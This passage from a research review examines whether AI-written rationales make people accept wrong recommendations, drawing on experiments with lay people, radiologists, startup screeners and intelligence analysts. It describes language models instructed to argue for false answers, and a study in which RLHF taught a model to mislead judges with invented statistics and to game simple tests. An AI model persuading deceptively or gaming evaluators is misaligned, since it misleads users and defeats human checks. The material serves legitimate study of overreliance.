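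Another weakness of the comparison is that each participant saw the same assistant explain some answers and not others. Of these participants, 28 wrote that they had chosen a different answer from Theta's when Theta gave no explanation. One wrote that "one sentence answers felt incomplete". Some of the measured effect may therefore be distrust of unexplained answers from an assistant that usually explained more. People who had seen only unexplained answers might have accepted them more readily.

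When Theta was wrong, the explanations also raised participants' confidence from 4.92 to 5.47 out of 7. The share who wanted to ask a follow-up question fell from 65.3% to 27.6%, and such questions are one of the few ways a chatbot user might discover the mistake.

### Neutral and persuasive wording

If reasons persuade, more persuasive reasons should raise acceptance further. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues tested this in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026). They gave different displays to different people, so no one compared bare answers with explained ones, which can make the bare answers look incomplete.

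Each of the 320 participants judged either whether people in American census data earned more than a set amount or whether secondary-school students would pass a course. For each of 20 cases, they saw a list of facts and a prediction by GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, then made their own choice and learned whether it was correct. GPT-4o was right on about three-quarters of the income cases and two-thirds of the student cases.

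One group saw only the prediction. The other three also saw an explanation, which GPT-4o had written in response to one of these instructions:

- **Neutral:** explain the prediction.
- **Low persuasion:** explain it briefly in a persuasive style.
- **Extreme persuasion:** explain it briefly in "a propaganda and logical fallacies style".

The neutral and extreme texts for one woman in the income data, which both predicted a high income, show the difference. According to the neutral text, her 28 hours a week were less than full time, but executives often receive bonuses and stock options. The extreme text described her as "wielding her four-year college degree like a sword of triumph".

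The researchers had expected more persuasive text to increase reliance and reduce accuracy. Reliance differed between the displays (p = .03), but it was highest with the neutral text, the only one that raised it significantly above the prediction alone (p = .03). The increase with the mildly persuasive text fell just short of significance, and the extreme text added little. Accuracy didn't differ detectably between the four displays (p = .44), and participants were about equally good at knowing when they were right with all four.

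People relied more on a system that was right about 70% of the time but didn't become more accurate, which is odd. By the accuracy formula, if acceptance of right and wrong predictions both rose by five points, accuracy should rise by 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2 points. For accuracy to stay exactly level, acceptance of wrong predictions would have to rise about 2.3 times as much as acceptance of right ones. Marusich and colleagues looked at the two kinds of case separately and found that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. In some conditions, reliance rose more on wrong predictions than on right ones.

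This is the experiment's most direct evidence that rationales increase overreliance, but it is also the weakest, because the researchers hadn't planned the analysis and present it only as a graph, without giving numbers or a statistical test. Chance could also explain the flat accuracy. Each display had 80 participants making 20 judgments each, so random variation could easily hide a two-point gain.

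Extreme persuasion also measurably slowed people down. The clock started only after the whole text had appeared on screen, so the delay did not include time spent waiting for the text. The size of the delay is uncertain because response times varied a great deal in the persuasive conditions. Fewer people beat the AI's accuracy with the two persuasive texts (22.5% and 23.8%) than with the neutral text (31.2%) or the prediction alone (30.0%), but these differences were not significant.

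The propaganda failed, but that doesn't show that better arguments would fail. The instruction changed the tone of the text as well as its force, and most readers can recognise a sales pitch. A plain paragraph that admits a weak point and then answers it may be more persuasive. The text also came from a model that was old by the time the results appeared. Marusich and colleagues generated new explanations with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and found similar patterns on automated measures of tone and persuasiveness, but no participants read them.

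### Right advice followed more often

The used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues gives the clearest separate figures for right and wrong advice. GPT-5.1 judged whether each asking price was reasonable or overpriced and wrote a short explanation in German. Three car experts had determined the correct answers beforehand. All 240 participants had some experience buying or assessing used cars, but none were professionals.

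The researchers divided participants into four groups of 60 by varying whether they saw explanations and which verdicts they saw. Some saw only an overall verdict, while others also saw two separate verdicts that the model had reached from the photographs alone and from the technical details alone. Explanations raised the share of correct decisions by 2.1 points for people who saw only the overall verdict (from 61.8% to 63.9%) and by 3.8 points for people who also saw the separate ones (from 63.1% to 66.9%). Taken together, these gains were significant in the planned one-sided test (p = .025), but a two-sided interval just touches zero. Even the best group was well below the 75% that the AI scored alone.

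The gain came from correct advice, which participants followed 69.9% of the time without explanations and 74.6% with them (p = .007). They overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .515).

Mishra and colleagues caution against concluding from these results that explanations help people follow good advice without making them more likely to accept bad advice. They found no detectable difference between the effect on right advice and the effect on wrong advice (p ≈ .4). Wrong advice made up only a quarter of the cases, so the experiment measured its effect less precisely. Their confidence interval for overriding runs from roughly four fewer accepted errors per hundred to eight or nine more.

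Another part of the display, the separate one-word verdicts, which contained no argument, did detectably raise acceptance of wrong advice. Participants who saw them overrode wrong advice 35.8% of the time, against 41.9% for those who saw only the overall verdict (p = .040). The increase in following occurred when the two verdicts agreed. The researchers had chosen listings on which the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its verdicts agreed, so agreement was no evidence that the advice was correct.

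### Assistants that argue for the wrong answer

Readers can argue with a chatbot but not with a fixed paragraph. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people discussed questions with an adviser and could then change their answers.

In the first, 123 undergraduates answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and got 49% of them right. Each then had five short conversations with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, each about one of the questions. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to state falsehoods. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time with one group, half the time with another, and never with a third. Participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation,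 the model always argued against the participant's answer, on a question the participant had felt unsure about.

| Adviser's record in the first four conversations | Participants who adopted its answer in the fifth |
|---|---|
| Always right | 95% |
| Right half the time | 80% |
| Always wrong | 61% |

Given how unsure participants were, the researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance. Most people who had seen the adviser be wrong four times in a row still accepted its answer to the fifth question. They had noticed the errors, since they rated how often it was wrong at 5.6 on a scale of 1 to 7.

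Across all three groups, the model persuaded people in 82% of the cases where it argued for a false answer and 76% of the cases where it argued for a true one, a difference that was not significant. Participants' average confidence on the final question rose from 21% before the conversation to 76% after it, but their accuracy did not improve, going from 51% to 47%.

With feedback, people learned to distrust an adviser that was always wrong. Over the first four conversations, the rate at which it persuaded people who disagreed with it fell from 56% to 35%. In the second experiment, participants weren't told the correct answers, and an adviser's record made no reliable difference. Across all four experiments, Jones and colleagues report that people given feedback trusted consistently right advisers 67% of the time and consistently wrong ones 21%. Without feedback, they trusted the right ones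 38% of the time and the wrong ones 48%. Participants in the income and student tasks learned the answer after every case, which may help explain why the effects there were modest.

The third experiment comes closest to testing what the reasons add. Some participants had a conversation with the assistant, while others saw only a line stating the assistant's answer. The conversations were substantially more persuasive. In the fourth experiment, participants adopted answers from AI advisers more often than answers from human advisers (83% vs. 65%).

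These figures don't predict how often people will accept an ordinary system's mistakes. The researchers had instructed the model to persuade by any means, including lying, and an honest system that makes an error has no such instruction. In the first experiment they also chose the final question because confidence on it was low, so there was little to stop people from switching. Jones and colleagues call the results a "high watermark". The first two experiments had no group that saw a bare recommendation, so the 61% shows how far people followed a bad adviser but not how much of that was due to its arguments. In a conversation, unlike in a written paragraph, the model can also answer each objection as it comes up.

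### A favourable result without a recommendation

In *LLM4Trust*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) report a much larger benefit. They tested whether language models can predict how much one member of a network trusts another from existing trust ratings. Twenty volunteers answered 12 of these questions twice, once with a model's step-by-step reasoning and once without. The reasoning resembles a reasoning trace, the text a reasoning model writes before its answer. Participants were 28.97% more accurate and 24.73% more confident when they saw it.

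The volunteers almost certainly saw some reasoning that led to a wrong answer. The three models that wrote the reasoning matched the recorded trust level on only about 67% of cases in the same dataset, so around four of 12 randomly chosen questions would be expected to have faulty reasoning. Wang and colleagues don't report results for those questions separately, so their results don't show whether the volunteers accepted or rejected the faulty reasoning. Reasoning that is right two-thirds of the time would be expected to produce an average gain even if people accepted all of it.

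The comparison also differs from those in the other experiments. Wang and colleagues hid the model's final answer to encourage careful reading, so there was no recommendation to accept or reject. Participants in the other condition had no help. Those who saw the explanations may therefore have improved by working out the hidden answer from the steps, the same benefit a bare recommendation would have given them. Participants also saw each question twice, and familiarity may have helped on whichever version came second.

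### How large the effect on wrong answers is

Only two of these experiments give acceptance rates for wrong recommendations with and without a written explanation.

| Experiment | Wrong recommendations accepted, without explanation | With explanation | Test of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, no source links | 78.2% | 82.8% | None reported |
| Kim and colleagues, source links in both conditions | 68.2% | 76.9% | None reported |
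| Mishra and colleagues | 60.0% | 62.3% | Not significant (p = .515) |

Explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers by two to nine percentage points, from rates that were already high. In both experiments, most participants accepted a wrong recommendation even when it came without reasons, so the explanations account for only a small part of the accepted errors.

Explanations made people follow right answers significantly more often in the factual questions and the used-car task, and neutral explanations significantly raised overall reliance in the income and student tasks. The rise in acceptance of wrong answers is only suggestive. It appeared in all three experiments, and neither the factual questions nor the used-car task clearly showed that explanations affect acceptance of wrong and right advice differently. Acceptance of wrong answers did not fall in any of these comparisons, as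 it should have if explanations had given people a reason to reject bad recommendations.

The effects also failed to reach significance partly because the experiments were small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 65%, an experiment needs about 1,500 judgments of wrong recommendations in each group, and more if each person makes several. The used-car experiment had about 480, and the income and student tasks had fewer than 500 for each display. Researchers usually make their simulated AI right most of the time for realism, which leaves few wrong recommendations to study.

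This uncertainty matters most where accepting a wrong recommendation does serious harm. In the used-car figures, the AI is right 75% of the time, and an explanation adds 4.7 points of correct acceptance and 2.3 points of overreliance. With those numbers, explanations do net harm only if accepting a wrong recommendation is more than about six times as bad as rejecting a right one. If overreliance really rises by 8.5 points, near the top of the plausible range, that threshold drops to about 1.7 times. A convoy stuck at a closed bridge is probably more than 1.7 times as bad as a two-hour delay, and it may well be six times as bad.

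## Are trained people less easily led by a wrong rationale?

Most participants in the experiments so far had no professional knowledge of the subject. A doctor or a staff officer might spot a flaw in an argument that a crowd worker would accept. Doctors who diagnose from images seem to resist wrong rationales better than lay people. The evidence is much less encouraging for decisions that depend on judgment, where nobody can look up the right answer.

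Training also changes how much harm a persuasive rationale can do. When a person who is right 90% of the time works with an AI that is right 80% of the time, the formula that counts only disagreements gives a weight of 0.08 to accepting right advice and 0.18 to accepting wrong advice. A rationale must then raise acceptance of right advice 2.25 times as much as acceptance of wrong advice to keep accuracy from falling. For someone who is right 70% of the time with the same AI, the ratio is about 0.6. Skilled people therefore have to be much harder to mislead than beginners for a rationale not to lower their accuracy.

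### Doctors and lay people with the same AI

The most direct comparison is a trial published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, in which 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions from photographs. Some saw only an AI's prediction, and others also saw a language model's written explanation or pictures of similar conditions.

*When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (DHInsights, 2026), a health-technology news article, reports that when the AI was wrong, its prediction alone cut lay people's accuracy by 14.6%, and the prediction with a written explanation cut it by 21.1%. When the AI was right, the explanation raised their accuracy by 13.4%, more than the prediction alone did. Lay people also became more confident in wrong answers after reading the explanations.

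Physicians' accuracy, by contrast, improved by 25.8% with the prediction alone and by 17.7% with the prediction and a written explanation. The difference was not statistically significant, and it does not support the idea that doctors need the explanation. The explanations did bring physicians' confidence closer to their accuracy, which could matter in a clinic, where a doctor who knows she is unsure can order a biopsy.

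MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* says that incorrect AI help did not lead clinicians into error. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, on the same trial, says the effect "fades sharply, though not completely, with clinical training". Columbia's wording is safer because the trial had four times as many lay people as physicians and could have missed a modest harm among the physicians.

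An older trial shows that clinical training does not protect against every flawed system. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave hospital clinicians written cases of patients with breathing failure, some with predictions from a deliberately biased model. The biased predictions lowered diagnostic accuracy by about 11 points. When clinicians also saw an image marking the regions that had influenced the model, accuracy fell by about 9 points, which was not significantly different from the loss without the image. The images contained no persuasive argument, but they didn't expose the bias either.

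### Radiologists and longer explanations

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues report a more favourable result for written reasons. They recruited 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and at least one scan, typing the diagnosis instead of choosing from a list. One group worked without AI. The others received advice from OpenAI's GPT-4 in one of three formats: a short answer, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a brief reason for each, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis.

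Radiologists given the step-by-step argument were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those given the short answer (p = .040). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that detailed reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors.

Their figures for how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4 suggest something else. The ranges below cover both correct and incorrect GPT-4 explanations.

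| Format of the advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Right diagnoses accepted | Wrong diagnoses accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Step-by-step argument | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |
| Ranked list of five (first item) | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |

Radiologists accepted wrong diagnoses about as often with the step-by-step argument as with the short answer, but they accepted correct diagnoses more often with the argument. GPT-4 was also right on one more case out of 20 when it wrote out its steps, which could raise average accuracy by up to five points. Much of the 7.2-point gain in accuracy could therefore have come from better advice.

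Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this problem in two ways. When they adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the step-by-step format still did better than the short answer (p = .016). When they kept only the cases on which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, accuracy was 94.0% with the step-by-step format and 89.6% with the short answer, but the benefit was not significant.

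The short answer averaged 63 words, and in the published example it gives the scan findings before it names the cancer. It was therefore not a true recommendation-only condition, and the experiment mostly compared short reasons with long ones.

Radiologists often accepted wrong diagnoses from the ranked list, but GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format. The radiologists may have accepted these diagnoses because the list was persuasive or because those particular mistakes were easy to make. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that doctors who see five named options are less likely to think of a sixth.

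Still, these radiologists rejected about 70% of the wrong diagnoses in the two formats that offered a single answer, whereas most participants in the factual questions and the used-car task had accepted wrong recommendations. The tasks differ too much to compare exactly, but training surely explains some of that difference. Even so, GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the groups of radiologists.

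### Screening real proposals

The doctors in these trials were judged against a known diagnosis, but many professional decisions have no known right answer. *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, reports a field experiment, first described in a 2024 working paper, on people who decide which startups deserve a closer look. The researchers worked with MIT Solve, a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that funds startups working on social problems.

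The researchers randomly selected 48 of the 531 proposals that startups had submitted to a health equity competition. GPT-4 judged each proposal on five criteria and recommended passing or rejecting it. MIT Solve regards three criteria as factual: whether the product has at least a prototype, whether it addresses the competition's question, and whether it uses technology. The other two are matters of judgment: whether the application is complete, appropriate and intelligible, and whether it is good enough to be worth an outside reviewer's time.

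The researchers called 72 of the 228 people who screened the proposals experts. These were 20 MIT Solve staff members and 52 of its reviewers and affiliates, so the "experts" were people connected with the organisation, not necessarily trained in health. The other 156 were 113 business undergraduates and 43 students or recent graduates from a leadership programme. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), a press report on the study, calls all 228 "experienced", which is wrong for about two-thirds of them.

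Each person screened proposals under two of three conditions: without a recommendation, with GPT-4's recommendation, and with the recommendation and a rationale of around 200 words. A timer counted down two and a half minutes for each proposal. In all three conditions, people could read the full application and open an AI-written summary of it.

| Working paper's results (%) | No recommendation | Recommendation only | With rationale |
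|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with GPT-4 overall | 54 | 73 | 75 |
| Agreed when GPT-4 said pass | 78 | 88 | 88 |
| Agreed when GPT-4 said reject | 38 | about 60 | about 65 |
| Proposals passed | 68 | 62 | 57 |

The recommendation alone raised agreement by 19 points on average, and the rationale added two more. The rationale had a larger effect when GPT-4 rejected a proposal on a matter of judgment. People without GPT-4's help passed these proposals 76% of the time, compared with 56% for people who saw only the recommendation and about 45% for those who also saw the rationale (p = .006 for the difference between the last two). When GPT-4 rejected a proposal on a factual criterion, the rationale made no detectable difference (p = .689).

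This fits Fok and Weld's theory that an explanation helps only if the reader can use it to check the answer. A screener can look in the application for a prototype, but can't look up whether the proposal deserves a reviewer's time. For that judgment, the screener can compare the rationale only with their own impression, formed in under three minutes.

Experts followed GPT-4's rejections about as much as the students did, whether or not they saw the rationale. Lane and colleagues did find that when GPT-4 recommended passing a proposal, its rationale mainly influenced the non-experts. With only 72 experts, the study could have missed a moderate difference on rejections, but nothing in the results suggests that working for the organisation made anyone less easily led.

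### Did the screeners make better decisions?

Agreeing with GPT-4 more often isn't a mistake in itself. MIT Solve normally rejects about half of its submissions at this stage, but unaided screeners rejected only 32%. The researchers also made GPT-4 strict by having it pass only proposals that it scored at least 75% on every criterion, a threshold they call somewhat arbitrary. It rejected 28 of the 48.

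Successive versions of the study report different results on the quality of the proposals screeners chose. In a supplementary analysis using outside judges' ratings, the working paper reported that screeners who saw only the recommendation chose better proposals than both unaided screeners and those who also saw the rationale. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reported, from 3,002 screening decisions, that both groups with AI help did better than unaided screeners, but that adding rationales brought no improvement over the recommendation alone.

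In the newest version, which Wright quotes, the recommendation alone improved decisions and the rationale did not. Decisions in this version were compared with the judgment of four human experts, according to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a post on a technology company's blog. The versions differ on whether people given rationales did better than people given no recommendation. In all of them, adding a rationale increased compliance without improving decision quality.

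The newest version also finds that rationales reduced what the researchers call "productive overrides", in which a person rightly goes against the AI. Screeners who read rationales rejected more proposals that the expert panel would have advanced, although they also let through fewer weak ones. In the working paper, people overrode about 40% of GPT-4's rejections without a rationale and 35% with one. Some of the overrides that rationales prevented would have been mistakes, so the five-point drop is not entirely harmful.

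The working paper was more hopeful. Among people who saw rationales, those who clicked more in the application were more likely to override a rejection on factual criteria. Lane and colleagues took this as an early sign of "AI interaction expertise", a skill in questioning AI advice that has little to do with knowing the subject. But the click data can't show whether clicking led people to disagree with the AI, because, as the researchers themselves suggest, people who already disagree may click around to find support. The newest version emphasises the opposite tendency, for people to rely on a persuasive text instead of checking.

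A wrong rejection matters more here than a wrong pass, because only proposals that pass are reviewed again. As a safeguard, MIT Solve usually has two people screen each proposal separately and discuss it only if they disagree. The second screener is a weaker check when both have read the same rationale. If two screeners decided independently at the rates above on proposals that GPT-4 rejected on a matter of judgment, both would reject, and so skip the discussion, about 6% of the time without AI, 19% with the bare recommendation and 31% with the rationale.

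### Intelligence professionals

The study closest to military work is Hood's *The Devil You Don't Know* (2023), from the US National Intelligence University. Hood ran two sets of experiments during a research fellowship in 2020–21, while he worked for the agency that analyses satellite images and maps for the US government. In one set, people he describes as experienced professionals did cognitive tasks with an AI that gave more or less detail about how it had reached its recommendations.

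The professionals were more accurate when the recommendations came with more explanation. They also said they had relied on the AI more, but their decisions showed they hadn't. So an organisation that asks its analysts how much they depend on a system may get the wrong answer, as Skitka's experiment also suggested.

Higher accuracy without more reliance is a good sign. In a task with two options, let p be the AI's accuracy, which stays fixed, and let ΔH and ΔF be the changes in the rates at which people accept right and wrong recommendations. If people accept the same total number of recommendations as before, then p × ΔH + (1 − p) × ΔF = 0, and their accuracy changes by 2 × p × ΔH. Accuracy can therefore rise only if people accept more right recommendations and fewer wrong ones. Hood's result would then be a gain in discrimination, which explanations have seldom produced elsewhere. This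 assumes that "did not rely more" means "relied equally", which a non-significant difference doesn't establish.

Professionals who considered themselves experts engaged with the more sophisticated algorithms only grudgingly. When Hood let people choose how much explanation they saw, they disliked the AI less and were more accurate, whichever level they chose. In his other set of experiments, people who rated themselves as non-experts accepted more recommendations when the AI presented them differently each time. Self-rating is a weak measure of expertise. Hood's fellowship also ended before chatbots that write fluent arguments became widely used, so his results are weak evidence about that kind of text.

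### Knowledge, time and experience of errors

Knowing the subject gives the clearest protection, but only against mistakes that a trained person can see. In the skin trial, people did better than the AI on images with unusual features or stray objects, and the AI did better when the signs of disease were subtle, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*. A physician who sees that the AI has misread a pen mark can ignore its rationale, but if she sees nothing unusual, her training gives her no reason to doubt it.

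Forming an opinion first also helps. HospiMedica reports that participants relied on the AI more when they saw its explanation before making their own assessment. However, Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier research in which diagnostic suggestions improved doctors' accuracy when they came before the doctor had formed a hypothesis but did little afterwards. Doctors who have already made up their minds may therefore resist correct advice as well as wrong advice.

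The effect of time is harder to assess because none of these experiments varied the time limit and the rationale together, but the proposal screening shows why it probably matters. If GPT-4 wrote around 200 words on each of five criteria, the full rationale came to about 1,000 words. Reading all of it in two and a half minutes would require a speed of 400 words a minute, faster than most adults read, and would leave no time for the proposal. Screeners took no longer with rationales than without them, so any time they spent on GPT-4's argument left less time for the proposal.

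People in these studies also had little chance to learn how the AI goes wrong. The proposal screeners practised on three sample cases, but without AI recommendations. Jones and colleagues found that people learned to distrust a bad adviser only when they got feedback, and professionals often work without it. A radiologist may eventually see a biopsy result, but a screener who rejects a good startup on the AI's advice will probably never learn that the advice was wrong.

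### Military operators

None of these experiments gave serving military personnel the same recommendation with and without a written rationale. Hood studied people in an intelligence setting, not operators making decisions in the field. Experiments on "agent transparency", in which operators of simulated unmanned vehicles see some of a system's reasons for its plan, are closer to military tasks, but they use short status displays rather than argued paragraphs.

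Any estimate for officers therefore depends on how closely their decisions resemble those researchers have studied. Whether the bridge on the northern road is open can be checked, like whether a startup has a prototype. An officer who has the engineers' latest report and time to read it can reject a wrong recommendation, however well the system argues for it. Whether the enemy expects a convoy on that road is a matter of judgment, more like whether a proposal deserves a reviewer's time. On that kind of question, the people from MIT Solve yielded to the rationale about as much as the undergraduates did.

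## Why does a rationale persuade when the answer is wrong?

An officer who can't find out whether the enemy expects the convoy still knows that the system gave good reasons for taking the northern road. How much those reasons should count depends on how often the system gives equally good reasons for a bad road. If it can argue well for any road, a good argument for the northern road is almost no evidence that it's the right choice.

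### What a convincing rationale is worth as evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, gives the exact weight. Let p be the share of a system's answers that are right, a the share of the right answers that come with a convincing rationale, and b the share of the wrong answers that do. When a reader sees a convincing rationale, the chance that the answer is right is:

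p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Suppose two systems, X and Y, are each right 80% of the time. Both write a convincing rationale for 90% of their right answers. System X also writes one for 85% of its wrong answers, while System Y does so for only 40%.

| Of 100 answers (invented figures) | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Right, convincing rationale | 72 | 72 |
| Wrong, convincing rationale | 17 | 8 |
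| Right, unconvincing rationale | 8 | 8 |
| Wrong, unconvincing rationale | 3 | 12 |
| Chance the answer is right if the rationale convinces | 81% | 90% |
| Chance the answer is right if it doesn't | 73% | 40% |

A convincing rationale should raise the reader's belief that the answer is right from 80% to about 81% if it comes from System X, and to 90% if it comes from System Y. The increase is larger for Y because Y gives convincing rationales 2.25 times as often when it is right as when it is wrong, while X gives them only 1.06 times as often.

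Most of the useful information is in the rationales that fail to convince. When there are two options, a reader of System Y should choose the other option if the rationale is unconvincing, because only 40% of those answers are right. That gives 84 correct decisions out of 100, compared with 80 from accepting every answer. System X's answers with unconvincing rationales are still right 73% of the time, so its reader should accept those too, and judging how convincing the rationale is can't improve any decision. A rationale from System X could still help by naming a fact that the reader can look up, but the benefit would then come from looking it up.

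### Right and wrong answers rated alike

On the hard factual questions that Kim and colleagues used, the explanations were no better than System X's. Participants rated on a scale of 1 to 7 whether each response offered good justification for its answer. Without source links, answers with explanations scored 5.52 when they were right and 5.51 when they were wrong, while answers without explanations scored 2.58 when right and 2.81 when wrong. An explanation raised the rating by roughly three points in both cases, so a high rating was no sign that the answer was right. Participants even rated the explained wrong answers slightly higher than the explained right ones for helping them decide (5.32 against 5.14).

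This tie is partly due to the experiment's design, in which ChatGPT was told to defend the wrong answers. A model that answers freely might argue less convincingly when it is wrong, although the researchers found that these responses resembled ChatGPT's ordinary replies. Readers who knew more about these hard questions would presumably have noticed more of the flaws. When the responses also included source links, the ratings did differ, at 5.99 for right answers and 5.44 for wrong ones.

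We need to explain why readers give rationales more weight than they deserve, and why models can write them as well for wrong answers as for right ones.

### Judging a text by its appearance

The elaboration likelihood model, a standard account of persuasion in psychology that Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out in 1986, describes two routes to persuasion. On the central route, a person weighs the arguments, while on the peripheral route, they rely on cues that take little effort to notice, such as how long the message is or whether its source seems expert. People take the central route when they have both the motivation and the ability to think the message through.

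People who answer trivia questions for a flat fee have little motivation to evaluate an explanation carefully, and those who have never heard of the subject lack the ability. Kim and colleagues say such readers may instead rely on the explanation's fluency and superficial signs of expertise. An explanation that gives a satellite's name and exact launch date has both, whether or not the date is right.

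The time participants spent suggests that many did not weigh the arguments. When there were no source links, an explanation added about two seconds to the average time on a question if the answer was right, and about ten seconds if it was wrong. One of the published explanations is about 80 words long, which most adults need around 20 seconds to read. Participants must have skimmed the explanations or skipped some of the thinking they did when given only an answer.

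Three of the explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at around 213 million and the continent's at around 430 million. A single division shows that the share is about half. Participants agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it didn't (p = .002), so some people were reading for content. But they still accepted the answers with self-contradicting explanations about as often as wrong answers with no explanation at all (73%). The comparison is rough because the contradictions were all on three particular questions.

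Some researchers go further and suspect that any text that looks like a reason will persuade people. They usually cite a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, in which people asked to cut in at a photocopier. Bystanders agreed more often when given a reason, even an empty one such as needing to make copies. The empty reason helped when the favour was small but not when it was larger, as the two-route account would predict.

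Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tried a similar control on AI explanations. Language models explained forecasts of a household's electricity use in prose, and two language models then judged how reliable each forecast was. The explanations didn't improve accuracy on any of five tasks, and the researchers attribute the judges' higher confidence to the presence of text, whatever it contained. This is weak evidence about human readers, because no human took part. In the first experiment, the prose also added no detectable confidence beyond the figures it put into words (3.92 against 3.81 out of 5, p = .62).

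### Treating the answer as true for a moment

Even a careful reader may give a rationale too much weight. In a 1991 review, the psychologist Derek Koehler concluded that people who explain or imagine how a claim could be true become more confident that it is. On his account, explaining a claim requires a person to assume for the moment that it is true, which leads them to interpret the evidence in light of that assumption and think less about alternatives. An officer who follows an argument for sending a convoy by the northern road pictures the trucks crossing its bridge and is less likely to consider that the bridge might be closed.

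Koehler's conclusion is about people who came up with explanations themselves, and reading someone else's may have a weaker effect. But in experiments with AI explanations, confidence also rises without a matching rise in accuracy. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people did a hard task alone, then saw an AI's prediction, then saw an explanation. They got 37.0% right alone and 48.8% at the end. The explanation added nothing to that gain but made them significantly more confident (p = .010).

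If the temporary assumption matters, people who already hold a view should be harder to persuade, and they were in the same experiment. Each extra point of confidence before seeing the AI's answer was associated with 42% lower odds of switching to it when it differed from their own. If one person had a 50% chance of switching, someone one point more confident would have a 37% chance. This is a correlation, and confident people may have known more.

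Students in a pricing experiment resisted good advice in the same way. In Smith School of Business' *Explaining Away AI Insights*, 363 business students set a nightly rent for an imaginary flat, then each received a recommendation that would have raised their expected income. They could ask for an explanation before settling on a price. Only half did, and many of those kept their original price, so they were underrelying on the advice. Some of the resistance came from a dislike of lowering the price, since students told to lower it accepted less often than those told to raise it.

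### Readers who are satisfied stop looking

An explanation also makes people less likely to feel that something is missing. In Kim and colleagues' study, among participants who saw a correct answer without source links, 71.4% wanted to ask a follow-up question when the answer had no explanation, and 28.2% did when it had one. For wrong answers, where a follow-up might have exposed the mistake, the share fell almost as far, to 27.6%.

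Checking the sources would often have helped. When responses included source links, participants who opened at least one were right 37.0% of the time when the assistant was wrong, compared with 24.2% for those who opened none. People who click may be more careful in general, so the links may not explain the whole difference. But 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. Participants also clicked slightly less often when the response included an explanation, though that difference could be chance (p = .086).

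*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) similarly found that participants who said they relied more on an AI system used its explanations more often in deciding (a small correlation, r = .26), while those who used the underlying evidence reported relying on the system less. These correlations don't show which came first. Trusting a system may make people less likely to open the evidence, or reading the evidence may make them trust the system less.

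### Training on human approval

A rationale can persuade people of a wrong answer partly because of how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, then adjusts the language model so that its answers score better. This process uses people's approval as a substitute for correctness, so it can reward a wrong answer when people can't tell that it is wrong.

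*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured the gap with human judges before and after such training. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, the model wrote a computer program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. Judges earned more for correct judgments. The reading task used two reward models, one built from careful judgments of similar arguments and one from the preferences of ordinary chatbot users. For programming, the reward was for passing the two simplest tests, because pilot participants had mostly relied on simple tests.

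| Task and reward | Wrong outputs that judges accepted, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, careful judgments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, chatbot users' preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The judges' overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the model was hardly more often correct. The judges had not become lazy, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's work in the programming task.

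Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, or invented evidence unrelated to the question. After training, it still invented evidence, but this evidence was relevant and included statistics. One judge wrote that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The arguments also stuck to one answer, and their logical errors were harder to see. In terms of Bayes' rule, training on approval raised b, the share of wrong answers with a convincing rationale, but did not change p. It also removed the self-contradictions that had helped some participants in the factual-question experiment.

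When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for being correct instead, it became more accurate and misled people far less often, so the reward was the cause. The size of the effect may not carry over to current systems. The models were small ones from 2023, and the judges had only three minutes with a passage of about 3,700 words. They could not read it all in that time, so they had to depend on the argument. A reader with time to read the passage would have caught more errors.

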